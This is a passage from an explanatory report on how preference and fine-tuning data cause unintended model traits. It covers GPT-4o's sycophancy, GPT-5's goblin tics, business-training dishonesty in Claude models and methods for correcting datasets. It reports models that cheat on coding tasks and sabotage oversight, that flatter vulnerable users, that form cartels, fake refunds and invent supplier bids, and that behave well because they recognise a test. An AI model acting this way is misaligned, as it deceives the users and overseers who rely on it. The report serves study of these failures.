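Some of Transluce's datasets did not produce the same side effect when the team trained on them again, and many raised the target behaviour only modestly. Naturally occurring data also seems to have weaker effects than data constructed by researchers. Wang and colleagues found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent. Training that rewarded cheating on real coding tasks did not cause broad misalignment, but it made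 the model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Surprising side effects do occur in commercial development, however. Ye and colleagues note that a dataset meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

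## Traits that developers traced to their own training

Researchers built most of the datasets in the previous section to test an idea. Commercial developers often start instead with a finished model that has an odd trait, and have to work out which part of its training caused it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published diagnoses of three such traits. These accounts cover widely used models at full scale, which academic experiments rarely do, but outsiders have to judge each diagnosis by what the company chose to report.

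### Flattery in GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users soon complained that it flattered them. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI later acknowledged that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

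In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons during reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

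Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but separate tests can miss the changes' combined effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.4. Any one change leaves the flattering answer 0.6 points behind, but all three together put it 0.2 points ahead. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy from the earlier formula would then multiply the odds of flattery by 7.4.

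The combined model also did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users' clicks favour agreeable answers, a trial like this will tend to approve a model trained on those clicks, so it was unlikely to expose the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and has since called that the wrong decision.

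The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the model's metrics are good. It also said it would revise how it collects feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

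There is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, since the trait appeared with the update and OpenAI removed it by going back to the earlier model. There is much weaker evidence that the thumbs signal was the cause, because the rollback reversed every change at once. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published a version of the update trained without the thumbs signal or a measurement of how sycophantic the model was before and after. The diagnosis is plausible mainly because it agrees with the experiments on human labels described earlier. It also fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people favour agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do when they click a thumb.

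### Goblins in GPT-5

The second trait, a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, was harmless and much easier to count. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. OpenAI reports in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. A few months later, OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

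This time the team looked at where the words appeared. One of ChatGPT's optional personalities, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that told the model to use playful language and not take itself seriously. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word came up about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as elsewhere. The system prompt accounts for some of this, but it didn't mention goblins, and it couldn't explain why the mentions were increasing from one model to the next.

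OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creature words became more common in training samples with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

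OpenAI describes a loop that could carry the habit further:

1. A reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of the answers that earn a high reward contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it generates during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for SFT.
5. The model, now trained to imitate the word as well, produces it even more readily.

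The fourth step, SFT on the model's own outputs, makes this a data problem. A KL penalty limits how far reinforcement learning can take a model from its reference model, but this SFT moves the reference model itself. Suppose 0.1% of answers mention a goblin and each round of reinforcement learning triples the odds. If each round starts from the rate the last one reached, three rounds raise the rate to 2.6%, although no single round changes the model very much.

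When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were relevant. OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to an instruction that bans mentioning a list of creatures unless one is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

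This is the best documented of the three cases. OpenAI found the trait concentrated under one prompt, found that a reward used for that prompt favoured it, and saw it increase during training both with and without the prompt. OpenAI also compared outputs for the same task, which rules out the possibility that some tasks invite both goblins and high scores.

This result doesn't show that the word itself raised the reward. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and those qualities may have raised the reward instead. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a duller noun and scoring the answer again, as other researchers did with bold text and jargon, but it reports no such test. The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which creature words had an advantage of any size, so it is not a label balance and can't be used in the log-odds formula.

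The explanation for the spread is less certain. OpenAI says the evidence suggests transfer from Nerdy training, which could have happened in at least two ways. Reinforcement learning under one prompt changes parameters that the model uses under every prompt, and the reused outputs could have taught the word directly. The matching increases during training support the first explanation, and the SFT data makes the second likely for GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not train a model in which only one was possible, so their relative importance is unclear. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after March only because users could no longer select Nerdy, so the drop doesn't show whether the repairs to training worked.

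The spread also differs from what Dubiński and colleagues found with insecure code, where misbehaviour appeared mostly when the prompt resembled the training data. Mentions of goblins remained far more common under the Nerdy prompt, but they also appeared without it. A developer who gives a model one personality for a small group of users can apparently change how it talks to everyone else.

### Business skills and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

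The third case concerns how models behave when running a business, which the company Andon Labs tests with a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. A model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers by email, haggling with them and setting prices. Its score is its final bank balance. Andon Labs reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7, its predecessor Opus 4.6 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, had all pursued profit dishonestly. The misconduct across these models included forming price cartels and falsely claiming to have paid refunds.

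According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), Opus 4.7 received training focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents, meaning other AI systems that try to cheat or exploit it. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out for Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking by Opus 4.8 in the simulation. The new model still fixed prices with competitors, though less often, and it made much less money. The table shows final balances at two effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts.

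| Effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |

Anthropic attributes the lower earnings to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.7 negotiated prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted. One would expect a model to lose these skills without training in business and in resisting adversaries, so the losses fit Anthropic's account quite well.

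Other failures fit that explanation less well. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. At max effort, it also used about five times as many reasoning tokens as it did at high effort, or as Opus 4.7 did at max. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning filled the model's context, so it had to condense its notes more often and forgot things. That would explain why Opus 4.8 earned less with more effort while Opus 4.7 earned more. The high-effort row is therefore probably the better guide to how much the missing training reduced earnings, and Anthropic made high effort the default for Opus 4.8. Even the 27% difference in that row may partly reflect other differences between the models.

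Opus 4.8 was also more honest in tests unrelated to vending machines. It was the first Anthropic model that never passed on flawed results uncritically in a test for that behavior, and its rate of overconfidence in another test was a tenth of Opus 4.7's. Removing the business training may have made the model more honest in general, as the work on narrow data would suggest, or unrelated changes may have done so. Anthropic did not isolate the effect. It also did not explain how it identified the business training as a cause, or say whether Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which misbehaved in similar ways, had received the same training.

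Caution might also partly explain the cleaner behaviour. Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation. When it declined to do something unethical, it tended to cite the risk of punishment in its written reasoning, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited integrity.

In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reports that deceptive negotiation returned in June with Claude Fable 5, which told a supplier about a lower quote from a rival distributor that did not exist. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap that large in either direction would occur about 10% of the time. Earnings did not recover despite the dishonesty. Anthropic gives Fable 5's best balance as $5,680, slightly below Opus 4.8's.

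Claude Opus 5, released in July, did make money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it reached a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids and breaking agreements with rival agents. Several models competed in this run, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table. In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic calls it the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of many kinds of behaviour. Both results can be true, because a broad audit may contain few situations in which lying is as profitable as it is in this simulation. Anthropic said in May that it was working on training to restore business skills without the dishonesty, but it has not disclosed whether Fable 5 or Opus 5 received any of that training.

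### Rewards and labels

Each suspected cause had some justification. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually does mean something went wrong. Goblins are one way of being playful, and a vending business needs a tough negotiator. In each case, the training probably produced some of what its designers wanted, along with something they were not measuring. No company reports retraining the same model with only the suspected cause removed, which would be the most informative experiment.

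The cases also provide only limited evidence about preference datasets. The GPT-4o case is the most relevant, because a thumbs-up is a person's label on an answer. But OpenAI doesn't report how often agreeable and critical answers to similar prompts received a thumbs-up, so the case can't be connected to the earlier account of label balance. OpenAI's explanation also depends on how heavily the clicks were weighted relative to the other rewards, since the same clicks with a smaller weight might have done no harm.

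The habit of mentioning goblins began with a reward that scored newly generated answers, so there were no chosen and rejected answers to count. A dataset was involved only once the outputs became SFT examples. OpenAI says such outputs can also end up in preference data, but it reports finding them only in SFT data. Because SFT has no rejected answers, the word's frequency is what matters there, which is also why filtering by word is a sensible repair.

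For Opus 4.7, even the kind of training responsible is uncertain. Ye and colleagues describe the cause as a dataset, but Anthropic's card refers only to training, in a passage about how different "training environments" affect alignment. That term usually means the tasks a model attempts during reinforcement learning. If that is the meaning here, the model may have learned to deceive because deception made money in those tasks, without anyone writing or preferring a dishonest answer.

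## Choosing data to set or correct a trait

A developer who knows what trait a model should have can build data for it. The usual method is to produce two answers to the same prompt, one with the trait and one without, and label the first as chosen. This method works well, although the two answers usually differ in more than the trait.

### Training a whole character

Maiya and colleagues published the first open version of the character training that companies such as Anthropic use. They gave 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a deliberately harmful one, to each of three chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). The method has three steps:

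1. **Describe the character.** The team writes about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. **Make preference pairs.** A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the description and answers prompts in character. These are the chosen answers. The model being trained answers the same prompts without the description, which gives the rejected ones. DPO follows, at $\beta = 0.1$, with a small SFT term on the chosen answers.
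3. **Have the model write about itself.** The newly trained model produces 10,000 reflections, such as a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. SFT on these 12,000 transcripts completes the training.

For the humorous character, a joke about hot dogs would be the chosen answer and the model's usual explanation would be the rejected one. The third step is meant to add details of the character that the ten statements leave out.

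To test whether the characters persist when the model is told to drop them, the team trained a classifier to recognise which of the 11 had produced an answer. They then added instructions to 500 prompts to drop any role-play and respond naturally. On average, the trained characters stayed more recognisable than characters created with a system prompt or by steering, which adds a trait's direction to the model's activations as it writes. In another test, the original model gave an ordinary first answer and the trained model had to continue after "Tell me more." The classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, measures how recognisable the character still was.

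| Model | After the preference pairs | After the reflections too |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The reflections clearly helped, but they also added more training. The team did not compare them with an equal amount of other text in the same character, so the improvement may not have come mainly from self-description.

The three models also became more alike. The average correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving character. This may be partly because they picked up GLM's habits. GLM wrote every chosen answer and none of the rejected ones, so the labels favour anything it does more often than the student, as they do with the two Qwen models in Olmo 3's data. Having GLM also write the rejected answers, without the description, would remove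 that difference.

Maiya and colleagues report almost no loss of ability except with the harmful character, which gives subtly wrong answers on purpose. But their results show that Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.4 with the loving character, while its score on a test of commonsense reasoning rose from 59.5 to 70.0.

### Calming Gemma with 280 pairs

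Changing a single trait can take very little data. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B, which tends to write despairing answers when a user keeps rejecting its work. The researchers gave models tasks, many of them number puzzles with no solution, and told them up to seven times that they were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the frustration expressed in each answer from 0 to 10; one answer that scored 10 contained 32 crying emojis. More than 70% of Gemma's eight-turn conversations reached a score of 5 or more, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

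Gemma's greater frustration seems to come from post-training. The pretrained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of frustration when the researchers had them continue the same half-written answers. Post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Google has not released Gemma's training data, so the researchers could not search it for the cause.

Researchers got calm answers from Gemma by adding reassuring sentences to the prompts. They kept only conversations in which every answer scored 0 or 1 for frustration, then deleted the reassurance. They paired each calm answer with a frustrated one that Gemma had given to the same question after the same number of turns. One pass of DPO over 280 such pairs cut the share of answers scoring 5 or more from 35% to 0.3%. The pairs contained only number puzzles, but frustration also fell on factual questions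 and everyday requests. Gemma's scores in mathematics, science, reasoning and emotional understanding did not drop.

Gemma wrote both answers in every pair, so these labels can't favour another model's habits. They may still favour positivity as well as calm, because the deleted sentences also told Gemma to stay positive. After repeated rejections, the trained model began one reply with "You are relentless, and I appreciate that!"

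SFT on 650 calm answers, mixed with 500 ordinary examples, did not reduce frustration, and one version slightly increased it. This fits the earlier evidence that training on a contrast between two answers can change a trait much more than imitation can. But SFT can reduce frustration. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes training a model on 6,000 of its own correct mathematics solutions, narrated calmly, and 1,500 episodes in which it found and fixed a planted error. This reduced the rise in frustration after rejection by 1.78 points. Two other interventions reduced it as much but made the model worse at correcting errors, a side effect that general benchmarks could miss.

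The repair to Gemma works better at preventing a downward spiral than at stopping one that has already begun. When the researchers started the trained model partway through an extremely frustrated answer, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. They also worried that training might remove the expressions of frustration but leave whatever internal state produced them. This doesn't seem to have happened in Gemma, since signs of emotion in the middle layers also weakened, and training only the later layers did not work. But they warn that more capable models might learn to hide such states.

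### Whether personality training changes decisions

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, tested whether preference pairs can change what a model decides, as well as its manner, such as how calm its wording is. They used the "Thinking" and "Feeling" types from the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire. Each of 12,159 prompts came with a Thinking answer, which stressed logic and consistency, and a Feeling answer, which stressed personal values and relationships. For each of four small Llama and Qwen models, the team trained one copy with the Thinking answers labelled as preferred and another with the labels reversed. Only the labels differed, so any consistent difference between the copies must come from the labels.

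Both copies then faced tasks in which they had to interpret or choose. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Behaviour | Thinking | Feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Judges an indirect reply to be unclear | 2.7% | 72.4% |
| Picks the slot machine with fewer past results | 84.2% | 31.3% |
| Asks for more information when recommending a film | 5.9% | 74.8% |
| Accepts a travel proposal | 39.0% | 18.8% |

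All four models differed in the same direction on each of these tasks, so the training changed decisions as well as style. It did this even at $\beta = 1$, a much stronger penalty than the usual 0.1. Scores on three ability tests mostly changed by about a point or less.

The evidence that the models acquired a personality is weaker. Three of the four rows would look the same if the Thinking copy had only learned to commit to an answer sooner, and the training answers may well have differed in decisiveness.

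The team also used a system prompt to instruct trained models to adopt the opposite type, and classed the trained tendency as retained in 73.9% of 138 comparisons. "Retained" means only that the model still differed from the original in the same direction. For example, Feeling training lowered Llama's choice of the less-tested slot machine from 74.3% to 31.3%, and a Thinking prompt raised it to 66.3%. This counts as retained, although the shift had shrunk from 43 percentage points to 8.

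### Scoring a dataset before training

More often, a developer has a dataset and wants to know which traits it will produce. Training a model on it and testing the result is slow, and reveals only the traits that someone thought to test. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, let the developer estimate a dataset's effect on a trait before training. Lambert explains that the method starts with only a written description of the trait.

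*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) gives a concrete recipe. Researchers combine five system prompts that call for the trait with 30 questions, and do the same with five that call for its opposite. For each combination they record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at one chosen layer. If $\bar h_+$ and $\bar h_-$ are the averages of the two sets of 150, the trait's direction is

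$$d = \frac{\bar h_+ - \bar h_-}{\lVert \bar h_+ - \bar h_- \rVert}$$

An example answer with activations $h(y)$ gets the score $\langle h(y), d\rangle$, its projection on that direction. For a preference pair, the useful quantity is the difference between the two answers:

$$\langle h(y_c) - h(y_r),\, d\rangle$$

Suppose the activations were only two numbers and the direction for flattery were (0.8, 0.6). A chosen answer at (3, 1) would score 3.0 and a rejected one at (1, 2) would score 2.0, so the pair would lean towards flattery by 1.0. The average difference over all pairs is used much like label balance, but it can also reflect a slight leaning towards flattery in answers that contain no compliments.

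The strongest reported prediction for preference data comes from a related method in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*. The method passes a dataset through a model before training and identifies many of the concepts the model represents, instead of one trait chosen in advance. Goodfire, which sells software for this, reports that its predictions of what DPO would strengthen or weaken had an $R^2$ of 0.9, meaning they explained 90% of the variation in what the model learned. In most of its tests, Goodfire trained Llama models on Dolci, the Olmo 3 preference data.

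The method also found problems that few people would have tested for. In one group of pairs, the chosen answers accepted harmful requests presented as fiction. Another group taught the model to supply links on sensitive topics, and almost all the links it then wrote were invented. A third consisted of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. After DPO, the model also began to praise users who asked nonsensical questions about physics, which an average over the whole dataset would have hidden because overall sycophancy hardly changed. As a check, Goodfire added mentions of goblins to some answers, which made the trained model mention them in about half its responses, and the method found and removed the cause. It could only partly fix the invented links and the praise for nonsensical physics questions.

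Persona vectors are narrower. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two sets of texts that taught a model the same seven false facts in different ways. Of eight trait directions, only sycophancy separated the two sets on every fact, and the more sycophantic set scored lower on evil for three of the facts. The paper notes that a screen with a fixed list of traits cannot flag a failure nobody anticipated. Reading the data is no substitute, because Ye and colleagues found that the researchers they tested barely beat chance at predicting side effects.

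A direction can also measure something other than its name suggests. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), 24 models fine-tuned on different traits all moved in a shared direction, which made up about half of each model's movement. Even training on opposite traits did not move models in opposite directions. Comparing two datasets' scores is therefore safer than interpreting one score alone. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method finds no usable direction for some traits, though researchers can sometimes use one from a related model.

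### Four corrections to one invented dataset

A developer who finds an unwanted tilt can correct it in several ways. Suppose that in each of 200 pairs, one answer contains praise and the other doesn't, and one answer is factually correct and the other is wrong. The answer with praise is preferred in 150 pairs. The correct answer is preferred in 160 pairs, including 120 of those 150 and 40 of the other 50. The developer wants the answer with praise to be preferred in 50% of pairs, without weakening the preference for correct answers.

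| Correction | Pairs | Praise wins | Correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 75% | 80% |
| Remove 100 pairs that praise won | 100 | 50% | 80% |
| Reverse 50 pairs that praise won | 200 | 50% | 65% |
| Give each pair that praise won a third of the weight | 200 | 50% | 80% |
| Add 100 matched pairs with the plain answer chosen | 300 | 50% | 80% of the original 200 |

The developer randomly picks which pairs to remove or reverse. Removal leaves the preference for correct answers at 80%, but loses half the evidence for it. Reweighting gives the same percentages and loses less evidence, because the unequally weighted pairs carry about as much information as 150 equally weighted ones.

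Reversal does the most damage here. In 40 of the 50 reversed pairs, the winning answer contained praise and was correct, so the new labels favour an error. But if the developer can find the 30 pairs in which a wrong answer with praise beat a correct answer without it, reversing only those lowers praise to 60% and raises correctness to 95%. Reversal therefore works well for correcting wrong labels, but poorly when the labels are right and the preferred answers happen to share a feature.

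The two answers in a matched pair are identical except for the praise, so the pair gives no evidence about correctness. In theory, this is the cleanest correction, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used a version of it to reduce reward models' bias toward jargon and vagueness. However, it requires writing new answers, and it is difficult to change only one thing. Razin and colleagues also found that DPO training on pairs with very similar answers can make the model less likely to produce the chosen answer.

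### Corrections to real datasets

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compares removing and reversing preference pairs in real data. OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests after SFT, but after DPO it complied with them if the prompt also contained a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers took 150 such prompts and subtracted the activations for the earlier refusals from those for the later harmful answers. They used the resulting direction to rank all 378,000 preference pairs, then changed the data and retrained the model.

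| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers | Effect on mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | None |
| Reverse the labels on those pairs | 78% | Small drop |
| Remove answers from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% | None |

In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. Reversing the labels probably worked well because the developers would have considered many of them wrong, as with the refusals that Movva and colleagues relabelled in the LMArena data. But some of the labels are debatable. The prompt in one of the top five pairs requests a poem mocking a public figure's looks, and reversing many such labels could teach over-refusal. The third row involves a different set of pairs, so its larger effect doesn't prove that choosing pairs by source is better than choosing them individually.

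Blank and colleagues used the same ranking method to remove pairs from the Olmo 3 data, but this did little to correct sycophancy because the data contained no obvious examples to remove. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs contained a user correcting a fact, and the model did not abandon a right answer in any of them. The source of the answers mattered more. Training on only the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, with answers from many models, increased sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full data. Tülu 3's original preference data slightly reduced sycophancy, but sycophancy more than doubled when the team kept Tülu 3's prompts and took every chosen answer from the large Qwen model and every rejected one from the small one. A developer with this problem would do better to change the models that write the answers than to look for bad pairs.

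Instruction data may be even harder to filter. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested ways to remove the examples responsible for broad behaviours. Some methods used activations, and another had a Gemini model read every example. The results were often worse than removing examples at random. If a tone runs through most of a dataset, removing any tenth of the data would not get rid of it. Dubiński and colleagues found that diluting bad data with good data can also fail, leaving the bad behaviour in place for prompts that resemble the bad examples.

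Reweighting has been tested less. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who secretly reverses some labels. One defence removes the pairs on which a reversed label could do the most harm, and a gentler one reduces their weight. The paper divides the remaining error into the harm from reversed labels that the defence misses and the harm the defence would do to clean data. The same trade-off applies when nobody has tampered with the labels but they have an unwanted bias, because stronger filtering also discards more of the correct information in them.

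### When experts write the chosen answers

Replacing model-written answers with human ones can introduce a new bias. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Over about a year, seven specialists looked for questions that existing models answered unacceptably by this framework's standards, and prepared better answers. They produced 2,782 instruction examples and 5,386 preference pairs.

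The specialists wrote 4,899 of the chosen answers, sometimes by editing a model's text, while models wrote all the rejected ones. In those 4,899 pairs, the expert-written answer is always the chosen one, a label balance of 100%. A model could therefore lower its loss on them by learning to sound like a scholar, whether or not it learned the framework's distinctions between consensus and legitimate disagreement. The labels can't be used to tell which of the two a trained model has learned.

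The pairs had little measurable effect of either kind. The team mixed them into about 190,000 other pairs. Three of the specialists then compared answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred the model trained with the new pairs in 28.0% of judgments and the one trained without them in 20.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The instruction examples had a much clearer effect, though they made up only about 0.1% of the instruction data. Specialists preferred the model trained on them to the baseline by 51.3% to 14.4%. Its answers were also more than twice as long, averaging 340 words against 152, and longer answers won more often. Some of the extra length was intended, because answers under the framework should include context and reasons, but the evaluation doesn't show how much of the preference was due to better judgment and how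 much to length.

The dataset allows a first test of the authorship problem. Models wrote both answers in the other 487 pairs, so expert authorship can't explain those labels. Researchers could train one model on these pairs and another on 487 of the expert-written ones, then compare the two. Specialists could also write some of the rejected answers, or make the smallest edit needed for a model's answer to fit the framework.

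### What balance to aim for

A model would learn nothing from a preference dataset in which the labels favored every feature, and every combination of features, 50% of the time. The reward model would give all answers the same score, and the ideal policy would be the unchanged reference model. The labels therefore have to favor or disfavor some features, and a developer has to decide which ones and by how much.

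One approach is to start from the behaviour and work backwards. If a share $a$ of the reference model's answers have a feature and the developer wants a share $a'$, the earlier formula for the ideal policy gives the label balance $p$ that would produce it:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{a'/(1-a')}{a/(1-a)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Suppose 20% of answers contain praise. At $\beta = 1$, reducing this to 5% requires a label balance of 17%, and increasing it to 30% requires 63%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the two balances are 46% and 51%. At the settings many developers use, only a few points of label balance separate rare praise from frequent praise. Developers can't hit so narrow a target by counting labels, especially since real training stops short of the ideal policy. A count can show which way to shift the balance, but the developer then has to train the model, measure the trait and adjust.

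Even a 50% win rate can be the wrong target for a feature that should have no effect. In the invented dataset, the answer with praise was also the correct one in 130 of the 200 pairs, so correctness explains some of its wins. If a reward model scores both features, adding 64 matched pairs would bring its score for praise to zero. Adding all 100 would bring praise's share of wins to 50%, but the model would then penalise praise. Shapira and colleagues' penalty for agreement avoids this kind of target by holding a trait at the reference model's rate.

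For matters of taste, another possible target is the mix of preferences that people have. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) try to keep that mix steady while a model repeatedly generates new answers and trains on them. This process otherwise exaggerates whichever style is already favored. GPT-4o first infers which qualities, such as conciseness or vividness, decided each human choice in a sample of UltraFeedback. A classifier then assigns qualities to new prompts in the same overall proportions, and the researchers use system prompts to elicit them from the model. After four rounds, the model had gained 2.11 points more on AlpacaEval than one trained by the ordinary repeated method, and its answers had lengthened less. But the method preserves people's mistakes along with their tastes, and it relies on GPT-4o's guesses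 about why they chose as they did.

Many traits also need a separate target for each kind of prompt. A developer may want warmth in replies about bereavement but not in replies to requests for code.
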